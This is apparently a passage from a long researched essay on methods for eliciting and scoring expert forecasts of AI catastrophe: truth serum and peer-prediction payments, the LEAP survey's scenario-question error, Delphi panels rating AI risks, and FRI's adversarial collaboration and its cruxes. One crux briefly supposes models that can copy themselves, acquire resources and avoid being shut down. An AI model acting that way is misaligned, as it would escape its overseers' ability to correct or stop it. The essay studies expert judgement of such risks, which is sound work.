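The "predicted" share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions, which gives extra weight to very low ones. An answer earns money if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. In the survey of language researchers by Michael and colleagues, 17% agreed with the claim about scaling up existing methods, but respondents had predicted 47%. If 47% is used as the predicted share, agreeing would have scored about −1.02 and disagreeing about +0.45.

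The organizer adds a prediction score to this and chooses its weight. For each possible answer, the score multiplies the actual share by ln(forecaster's predicted share / actual share), then sums the results. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions tell them something about everyone else's. Suppose AI researchers say whether they put the risk of a catastrophe at 10% or more, and that everyone starts out thinking the share of "yes" answers is equally likely to be 50% or 20%. Someone who privately thinks "yes" has one more reason to believe the 50% figure and expects 41% of colleagues to agree. Someone who thinks "no" expects 32% to say "yes". If everyone answers honestly, the opinion scores are:

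| Answer | If half say "yes" | If a fifth say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.32 | −0.51 |
| "No" | −0.24 | +0.19 |

Both people do best by answering honestly. The person who thinks "yes" can expect +0.09 for saying "yes" and −0.12 for saying "no", while the person who thinks "no" can expect +0.02 for saying "no" and −0.19 for saying "yes".

The calculation requires everyone to start from the same beliefs about the profession, and the two camps of AI researchers probably don't. Published surveys further weaken the incentive to answer honestly. If everyone has read that 47% of ESPAI's respondents answered 10% or more, everyone predicts about 47%. No answer is then surprisingly common, so lying doesn't reduce anyone's payment.

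Bayesian truth serum also has technical limits. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies it to language models, notes that honesty may not be the best strategy with only three respondents, and that predicting that 0% or 100% of respondents will give a particular answer can bring an unlimited penalty. When the scores for answers and predictions have equal weight, they cancel out across the group, so an honest group earns no more on average than one in which everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will.

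### Peer prediction and markets without an outcome

In Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's peer prediction method (2005), respondents give only their own opinion. The organizer uses each opinion to forecast what a randomly chosen colleague will say, then pays the respondent according to the forecast's accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule.

Suppose researchers who privately think the risk is high expect 80% of colleagues to agree with them, and researchers who think it is low expect 60% to agree. When someone answers "high", the organizer forecasts on their behalf an 80% chance that a colleague will also say "high". Under one version of the quadratic rule, they earn 0.92 if the colleague does and lose 0.28 if not. If everyone is honest, those who think "high" expect to earn 0.68 and those who think "low" expect 0.52. Anyone who lied while the others were honest would expect less. But if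 everyone says "high" whatever they think, everyone earns 0.92.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is one equilibrium among many in peer prediction, and that uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well. Even a minority of forecasters can gain by coordinating. In an example with 100 people, *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) shows that 40 of them can expect to gain by agreeing to misreport, provided they agree before they know their own opinions.

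Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that avoids rewarding this kind of uniformity. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each one the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last few people get a flat fee, and the organizer pays everyone else by how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. If the previous forecast was p, a person's own forecast is q and the final one is r, the payment is

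r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's contributions, and their forecast is used in place of the truth. Someone who lowers the forecast from 5% to 2% earns about 0.012 if the market closes at 2% and loses about 0.016 if it closes at 5%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so nobody is paid if everyone writes 5%.

An early forecaster could still try to mislead the later ones. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this stops being profitable once enough people with independent information forecast afterwards. How many are needed depends most on how informative each person's private evidence is. For extinction by 2100, that evidence is probably weak, and it is hardly independent, since most forecasters have read the same few books and reports. The proof also assumes, as the truth serum does, that forecasters share the same starting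 beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that small probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit.

### What these payments do to catastrophe estimates

None of these methods can detect an error that everyone shares, because they check answers only against other answers. If AI researchers have learned from one another that 5% is a respectable figure, reciprocal scoring pays them to keep saying 5%, which strengthens the social pressure that a survey ought to remove. ESPAI's published medians make it easy for respondents to coordinate on 5% without colluding.

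Forecasters who report sincere outlying views can lose much more money if their estimates are high than if they are low. Suppose an organizer pays $100 minus a quadratic penalty for missing the other group's median, which is 5%. A forecaster who believes 0.1% and says so loses 24 cents compared with writing 5%. One who believes 50% and says so loses $20.25, about 84 times as much. Under a logarithmic rule, the ratio is only about three to one. The choice of formula therefore determines how strongly the payment pushes the most worried people towards the middle, even if the organizer didn't intend this.

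Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores "silver-standard" because they are an imperfect substitute. They would trust the scores only where they prove useful, for example by reducing random variation in estimates or by predicting events that do resolve. They also suggest pairing every long-run question with a question about other forecasters' answers, so that people get some feedback within days. This modest use of the method gives people a reason to study opposing arguments without treating agreement as accuracy.

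### The evidence so far

Lehmann concluded that these mechanisms can't be recommended yet for science, policy or business. The evidence that they make people more truthful is sparse and generally weak. Most are too complicated to explain to the people they are meant to motivate, and those with the best theoretical guarantees tend to be the most complicated. Lehmann was most encouraged by the simple ones and called the 2021 reciprocal scoring results very promising, despite the flaws in the design.

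Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. The evidence for markets that settle themselves is weaker. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled at its final prices when the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders thought it was an ordinary market, so this doesn't show how they would have traded had they known how it would be settled.

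Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved the theory. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual proofs assume people want the highest average score, which isn't true of someone competing for one of five $100 prizes. They designed a mechanism for yes-or-no answers in which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) simulated payments for rankings, using invented data and real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. In the invented data, honest answers did better than random ones across the whole range of payments. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. None of these papers paid people to make forecasts.

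### The LEAP scenario question

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Whether progress was "rapid" will still be a matter of opinion in 2030, so to get forecasts it could score, FRI asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of that year. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario.

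Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The post distinguished three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" more often than any other scenario, and what share of panelists will choose it. FRI had asked the third, and its answer is not a probability.

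The expected share depends on the probability of rapid progress (p), the share of panelists who would say "rapid" if it happened (s), and the share who would say so if it didn't (u):

p × s + (1 − p) × u

A forecaster's best estimate of the share of a panel that will say an event happened equals their own probability of the event only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and right. In an example based on titotal's, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 49 of 57 panelists to say "rapid" if it happens and 13 to say so if it doesn't, so their best forecast of the share is about 37%. If someone with the same expectations about the panel forecasts 23%, they must think rapid progress has a chance of only about 0.3%.

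Hardly anybody would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and FRI did not remind respondents at the end what it was asking. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question. Many others probably did too, with some giving a probability and others a share, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

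The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the question, arguing that even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully forecast the other panelists' views, and that FRI can reward that forecast for accuracy. He also said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, but replied that a single answer mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the panel. Someone who is sure the panel will judge correctly and someone who thinks it will answer at random could both write 50%.

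The distinction matters for estimates of catastrophe. LEAP's later medians for 2100 are 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, and combining them requires a probability of rapid progress. Leaving out the moderate scenario, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of about 3.8%, while a 0.3% chance gives about 2%. Readers can't determine from the vote share which probability to use.

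titotal recommended asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then asking which one the panel will choose most often, or what share would agree with the respondent if progress really is rapid. FRI could score the questions about the panel in 2030 and leave the direct one unscored. The XPT had already separated its questions this way, with one answer for what people believed and another for what they expected others to say.

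## Delphi panels

Experts on a Delphi panel see one another's answers and can then change their own, whereas reciprocal scoring keeps forecasters apart and rewards them for guessing one another's answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) reported an early experiment in which they sought the most reliable consensus a group of experts could reach through questionnaires alone.

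### Round by round

Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, explained a version with four questionnaires:

1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate.
2. The organizers report the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. Anyone outside that range can move or explain why they won't.
3. The organizers pass on these explanations without names, along with the new range. The experts answer again and can say which explanations they find unconvincing.
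4. After seeing these objections, everyone answers a last time. The median of the last answers is the panel's estimate.

In a meeting, people tend to defer to a famous professor or to the majority. Anonymity weakens this pressure because panelists don't know whose estimate they are contradicting. Feedback can tell panelists about a relevant experiment that a colleague knows of, which an ordinary survey doesn't do. Repeated rounds give someone who wrote the first number that came to mind more chances to think. The organizers calculate the group's answer, so nobody has to agree to a compromise.

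How much panelists can learn depends on the feedback. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015), this feedback can consist of individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments. A panelist who sees only the median learns the group's middle estimate but not the reasons behind it.

### IDEA and SHELF

The IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method, takes its name from its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first work alone. For each question they give a lowest plausible value, a highest one, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. A facilitator then shows them the group's anonymous answers and leads a discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the organizers average these.

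The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which also starts with private estimates. But after a discussion, the experts settle on a single probability distribution together. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so they can agree on an answer without giving up their own views. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls this kind of combination behavioral, as opposed to a mathematical average. Settling on an answer together brings back some of the group pressure that Delphi was meant to remove, and SHELF relies on a good facilitator to contain it.

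### Accuracy on questions with known answers

A review of experiments, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), compared Delphi panels with the average of people who answered once, alone. Delphi did better in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures, so there is little reason to prefer it to a method like IDEA or SHELF for its accuracy. There is also hardly any evidence about how well Delphi predicts distant events. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) found apparently only one study of its long-term accuracy.

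Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on questions about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the density of a coral-eating starfish, before the answers were known. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. Before participants saw each other's answers, the typical group's average had about a quarter less error than the typical individual. Feedback and discussion cut the groups' error by about another sixth. Combining the answers of all 58 people was no more accurate than combining those of five to nine.

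Participants typically changed their best estimate on only three of the 13 questions that could be scored, but about two thirds of these changes were improvements. Some of the largest changes corrected plain mistakes. For example, one participant changed their estimate of starfish density from 60 to 0.6 during the discussion, and the true figure was 0.14.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 25 people in groups of five estimated whether 25 findings in social and behavioral science would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. After discussion, 254 estimates were closer to the truth, 121 further away and 250 unchanged. The average Brier score fell by 0.03, a useful gain given that participants' scores had ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25.

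Neither experiment had a control group that simply answered twice, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Participants could look up past temperatures or the size of the original study, but no comparable data exist for extinction. Discussion could still catch misread questions about AI. For example, somebody would probably have noticed that LEAP's scenario question asked for a share of panelists, not a probability.

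### The panel of 272 AI experts

The chart that put "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% comes from the largest Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries by emailing experts in their own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public sign-up form, and approaching others through professional networks. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited through the database and nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. There is no response rate for the public form or the professional networks.

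The panel answered online in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, panelists saw anonymous comments and histograms of the previous answers, and could revise their own. For some questions, an AI-written summary appeared above the comments. The questionnaire came filled in with each person's earlier answers, which saved effort but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

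The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI pursuing goals of its own. Panelists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios:

- In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures aimed at AI.
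- In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm for six of the risks. The 17% is the published 9% plus the published drop of eight percentage points.

| Risk | People who rated it | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
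| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | At least 5% |

The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, it put five at 10% or more, including environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%, and none below 5%.

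### What "catastrophic" meant

The gap between these figures and LEAP's comes mainly from the different thresholds. Catastrophic harm here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy. LEAP's event would kill about 800 times as many people as the million-death threshold. The financial threshold is probably the easiest of the three for catastrophic harm to reach. In comments on false information, one panelist calculated that $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year and argued that scams worldwide already cost far more. That panelist was forecasting something they believed was already happening, much of which would happen without AI. Another asked whether to estimate total harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI.

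The answer format could also have pushed the figures up. As with ESPAI's overall-impact question, an even split over five levels would give the worst one 20%, which is close to the panel's two highest figures. The panel didn't split its answers evenly, since its average severity for the worst risks was 3.49 out of 5 and an even split gives 3. But a panelist who put a few points in every box out of caution would still have raised the mean.

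The 24 figures can't be added up either. If the same disaster counted under every heading, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%. If the risks were independent, it would be at least 89%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn against concluding from the results that at least one catastrophe is highly probable.

Saeri and colleagues list several other limitations. The panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and each person rated the fields they worked in, where they may be most alarmed. In the reef study, neither self-rated expertise nor years of experience predicted accuracy, which is another reason for caution about having people rate their own fields. The levels of harm weren't equivalent across types of damage,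 and a loss of $50 billion fell into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The scenario descriptions were so short that panelists may have pictured quite different policies. A finer breakdown of the risks would have answered some of these objections, but the researchers thought it would ask too much of panelists, who already had to rate dozens of items in three rounds.

### Movement and drop-out

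Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the probabilities moved between rounds or whether their spread narrowed, although they have published the data. They say that sharp disagreement about catastrophic outcomes remained at the end. On questions about who is vulnerable to each risk, they defined consensus as at least 90% of answers lying within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of items reached consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a median at the top of the scale means that at least half the answers are there.

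Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If the 58 who left were unusually skeptical or unusually worried, the final answers would overstate agreement among the experts. In the reef study, the 18 people who withdrew had been about as accurate as the others in the first round, but they left because they were too busy. Panelists who think a survey exaggerates the danger could leave for that reason instead. Comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed would show whether their views differed.

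### Learning or conformity

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that panelists' opinions usually converge over the rounds, but this would happen whether they learned from one another or just gave way.

Suppose five panelists put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. They see that the median is 5%, and each moves halfway towards it without learning anything about AI. The answers are now 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 12.5% and 22.5%. The range has halved and the median is still 5%, but the mean has fallen from 13.6% to 9.3%. If they had seen the mean instead and moved halfway towards it, the mean would have stayed at 13.6% and the median would have risen to 9.3%. A panel's estimate of the risk can therefore change solely because of which feedback the organizers chose to show.

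When estimates can't be checked against an outcome, the way panelists revise them still gives some evidence of whether they are learning. If they are, those who know least should change their estimates most. Consistent with this, Wintle and colleagues found that participants who rated their own expertise lower changed their estimates slightly more and improved more. The evidence is harder to interpret when panelists don't change their estimates. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panelists may treat confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. They also argue that anonymity doesn't remove all pressure towards consensus, because panelists can still see what the majority thinks.

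The direction of the changes helps too. For each panelist, researchers could fit

change = a + w × (group median − first answer)

Here w is the pull towards the median and a is a shift that everyone shares. Pure conformity gives a positive w and an a of zero. A persuasive new argument should also move people who were already at the median, which would make a nonzero. But a positive w alone doesn't prove conformity. If first answers are partly random, people whose first answer was extreme will tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even without feedback. Others will move away from the median, so the overall spread needn't shrink. Only a control group that answers twice without feedback can measure this effect.

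Researchers can test panelists' written reasons in the same way. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, one participant lowered an estimate from 70% to 50% after the discussion revealed a mismatch between the sample size and the reported statistics. The participant had learned something, and any reader of the comment could have predicted the direction of the change. A panelist who moves from 20% to 8% and writes only that the group seemed confident has given no such reason. Researchers could hide the estimates, have readers predict each move from the comments, and check whether they do better than someone who knows only how far each panelist was from the median.

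Panelists' own explanations for changing their scores are weaker evidence. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) collected such explanations from three surveys in medical research. The most common was having had time to reflect, closely followed by considering other people's points of view, mostly after seeing their scores. But people may not notice, or may not admit, that they followed the majority. In some comments from Saeri and colleagues' panel, people gave a reason for changing their ratings, such as regulators' unique power to set binding standards, and in one a panelist refused to join the consensus. The team selected these comments partly for clarity, so they can't show how common either response was.

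A more informative design would vary the feedback at random, showing one group of panelists only the others' estimates, another only their reasons, and a third nothing. If the estimates alone moved people as much as the reasons did, the arguments would explain little of the convergence. Moving toward the group's estimates can still be sensible, but it adds no new evidence about AI.

### Influence on the published figure

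Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. Anonymity protects panelists from the reactions of colleagues and employers, but a panelist who wants to influence policy can still skew their answers. Many of the paper's 188 authors were also panelists, so they are publicly associated with the result even though their individual answers are anonymous.

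In a small panel, one answer can matter a lot. If one of the 120 people who rated dangerous capabilities wrote 100% instead of 10%, the mean would rise by 0.75 points, about ten times as much as a similar exaggeration would move ESPAI's mean. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, so the same change there would raise the mean by 2.6 points. That would lift the figure under pragmatic mitigations from just over 9% to 12%, past the 10% threshold that the paper emphasizes. There is no sign that anyone did this, but the rounds would make it easier, because the feedback shows panelists the current figure and how far it is from the one they want. An extreme first answer also appears in the histogram that everyone else sees.

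### Panels on the steps of an attack

Other Delphi-type studies have covered single steps towards severe harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical AI model could solve. They estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware, and repeated this for harder tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar IDEA procedure for whole chains of such steps.

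Splitting a risk into factors makes each question more concrete but multiplies the work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a two-round panel of nine experts. A single model of a ransomware attack had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, with intervals and written reasons. The team expected this to take weeks or months and left out factors whose starting probability was 85% or more. Errors can also compound. If a model multiplies ten factors and the panel overstates each by 20%, the result is about six times too high.

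Some panels aren't meant to produce probabilities. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 29 European AI experts rated policy questions over two rounds, and the organizers used the first round to find the issues on which the experts disagreed most.

People who know both AI development and a field such as biological weapons are scarce, and their time is expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants worried about using AI models as substitute experts, but there was also strong interest in testing the idea. A panel of models could run a hundred rounds in an afternoon, but it might have little disagreement to discuss, since the 241 models that answered ESPAI's question agreed far more closely than the researchers did.

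## Structured debate between people who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree study a question together, knowing who their opponents are, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Delphi panelists, by contrast, are anonymous and can keep or revise an estimate without saying what would change their minds.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended adversarial collaboration to limit the effect of motives and biases on reasoning, according to the encyclopedia article *Adversarial collaboration*. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig applied the method to a mistake much like the one in ESPAI's medians, where the narrower event got a higher probability than the broader one. They disagreed about whether people still make that mistake when a question asks for frequencies, so they designed experiments together, and the psychologist Barbara Mellers acted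 as referee.

Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments produced the first superforecasters, helped FRI bring the method to AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each side must first show that it can state the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree on which data would change their minds, often under a neutral moderator. These rules are meant to counter the effect of people's earlier beliefs on how they judge evidence. Slides from the American Society for Nutrition (ASN, 2022) cite studies in which scientists' earlier beliefs affected how they judged their own and their peers' research.

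Adversarial collaborations seldom produce a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 completed projects and found that the most common result was a better understanding of the problem that combined both views. Conflicts were mostly minor, though the projects took more work at the start than ordinary collaborations. The sample left out every project that broke down, so the average experience is probably worse.

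### Four months of argument in the XPT

Before trying a full adversarial collaboration, FRI put superforecasters and experts in the same tournament, the XPT, which had 169 participants. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, since Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

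The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then held discussions within teams, and later worked across teams. FRI paid for persuasive arguments, but it chose the questions itself and didn't require participants to say what would change their minds.

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI came from this tournament. Their median estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity were 2.13% and 12%, respectively. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

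Participants and readers suggested several reasons. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and couldn't absorb them while also debating a dozen other questions. Damien Laird, who took part, saw the teams post fewer comments and messages as the months passed. Peter McCluskey, also a participant, didn't notice any experts who knew much about machine learning, and he wasn't prepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

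Different starting estimates could also have kept the two sides apart, even if they had engaged perfectly with each other's arguments. Suppose both sides hear a new argument and agree that it is three times as likely to be available if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The expert's estimate rises from 3% to 8.5% and the superforecaster's from 0.38% to 1.1%, so the expert's is still more than seven times as high.

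Two forecasters who respected each other's judgment should have moved closer even without a new argument, because an opponent's considered estimate is evidence too. Karger and colleagues find the lack of convergence less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought and had little fear that anyone would ever check their long-run forecasts. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

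### Skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller project to test whether more effort and better opponents would reduce disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters. They also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%. This second group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

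Participants could earn hourly pay for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group. The two callers had to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change their estimates. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in when forum exchanges turned combative.

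The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The definition leaves out a world where AI takes control and most people survive, whereas ESPAI's direct questions also count permanent disempowerment.

| | Concerned group | Skeptics |
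|---|---|---|
| Median hours worked | 31 | 80 |
| Median estimate at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Who moved | 6 down, none up | 5 up, 4 down, 1 corrected a typo |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Little of that change seems to be due to the debate. Of the six people who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which the question didn't count, and the sixth gave no reason. FRI had no comparison group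 that followed the news for two months without debating, so it can't tell how many people would have changed their estimates anyway.

Small changes are common in other fields too. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run a joint experiment, but the AI forecasters couldn't.

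Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other side mostly matched what that side said. The concerned participants, for example, correctly listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence as skeptics' arguments. Seven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, compared with six and three among the concerned. Some participants still felt misunderstood, though, and being able to repeat an argument doesn't prove that someone understands why others find it convincing.

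### How to calculate the value of a crux

A good crux must be a question that could realistically go either way and whose answer matters. If an event would terrify everyone but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, people learn almost nothing on average from finding out whether it happens, because they already expect that it won't.

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two requirements in a "value of information". Let p be a person's current estimate of the risk, c the probability they give to the crux event, y their estimate of the risk if it happens, and n their estimate if it doesn't. Participants gave p, c and y. The last number follows from the other three, because the current estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones:

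n = (p − c × y) / (1 − c)

D(x, p) measures the gap between an old estimate p and a new estimate x. Under the logarithmic rule described earlier, it is the score that a forecaster who believes x expects to lose by reporting p instead.

The value of the crux is this gap averaged over the two answers:

c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p)

Take a concerned participant whom the study calls Yael, and the question of whether an AI evaluation group will find dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. The group is METR, formerly ARC Evals. It would have to conclude that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would raise the risk to 30.5% if it came. That implies 19.4% if it doesn't. The gaps are 0.0153 for "yes" and 0.0036 for "no", so the value is

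0.315 × 0.0153 + 0.685 × 0.0036 ≈ 0.0073

The most valuable question possible would be whether the catastrophe happens, because the answer would remove all of Yael's uncertainty. That question is worth 0.538 on the same scale, so the METR question is worth about 1.4% as much to Yael, which was also the concerned group's median for the METR question.

The skeptic Blake put the risk at 0.2% and gave the METR finding a 15% chance, but would raise the risk estimate only to 0.22% if it came. For Blake, the question is therefore worth about 0.01% of the maximum. Some other cruxes are worth nothing. For example, in the data that FRI published as *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic called Eve gave AI-assisted cyberattacks of a specified severity a 15% chance and put the risk of extinction at 3% whether or not they happen.

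Calculating how far a crux would close the gap between two people also requires a shared probability for the event. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22% for Yael and Blake. If METR reports the abilities, their forecasts will be 30.3 percentage points apart, up from 22.7 now. If it doesn't, they will be 19.2 points apart. Weighting these gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, which is one point, or about 4.6%, smaller than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on the logarithmic scale instead and report a reduction of 5.35%, which they translate into 1.2 points.

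This question was about as good as any they found. Most of the expected agreement comes from a "no" answer, which would make the concerned group a little less worried. A "yes" would push Yael and Blake further apart because Yael would react much more strongly.

A very low estimate also limits how likely any crux is to raise it by much. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day raise it to 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed their current one.

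### The cruxes they found

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour each. The table gives each group's median answers to six of these questions. FRI calculated each median separately, so the numbers in a row aren't always consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
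|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
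| AI solves the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The 11 skeptics and 11 concerned people form 121 possible pairs. The METR question, in its short or long version, was the best at closing the gap for 49 of those pairs, and no other question was the best for more than seven. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments about dangerous AI but said a demonstration would affect them. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold if METR found the abilities, though the median skeptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

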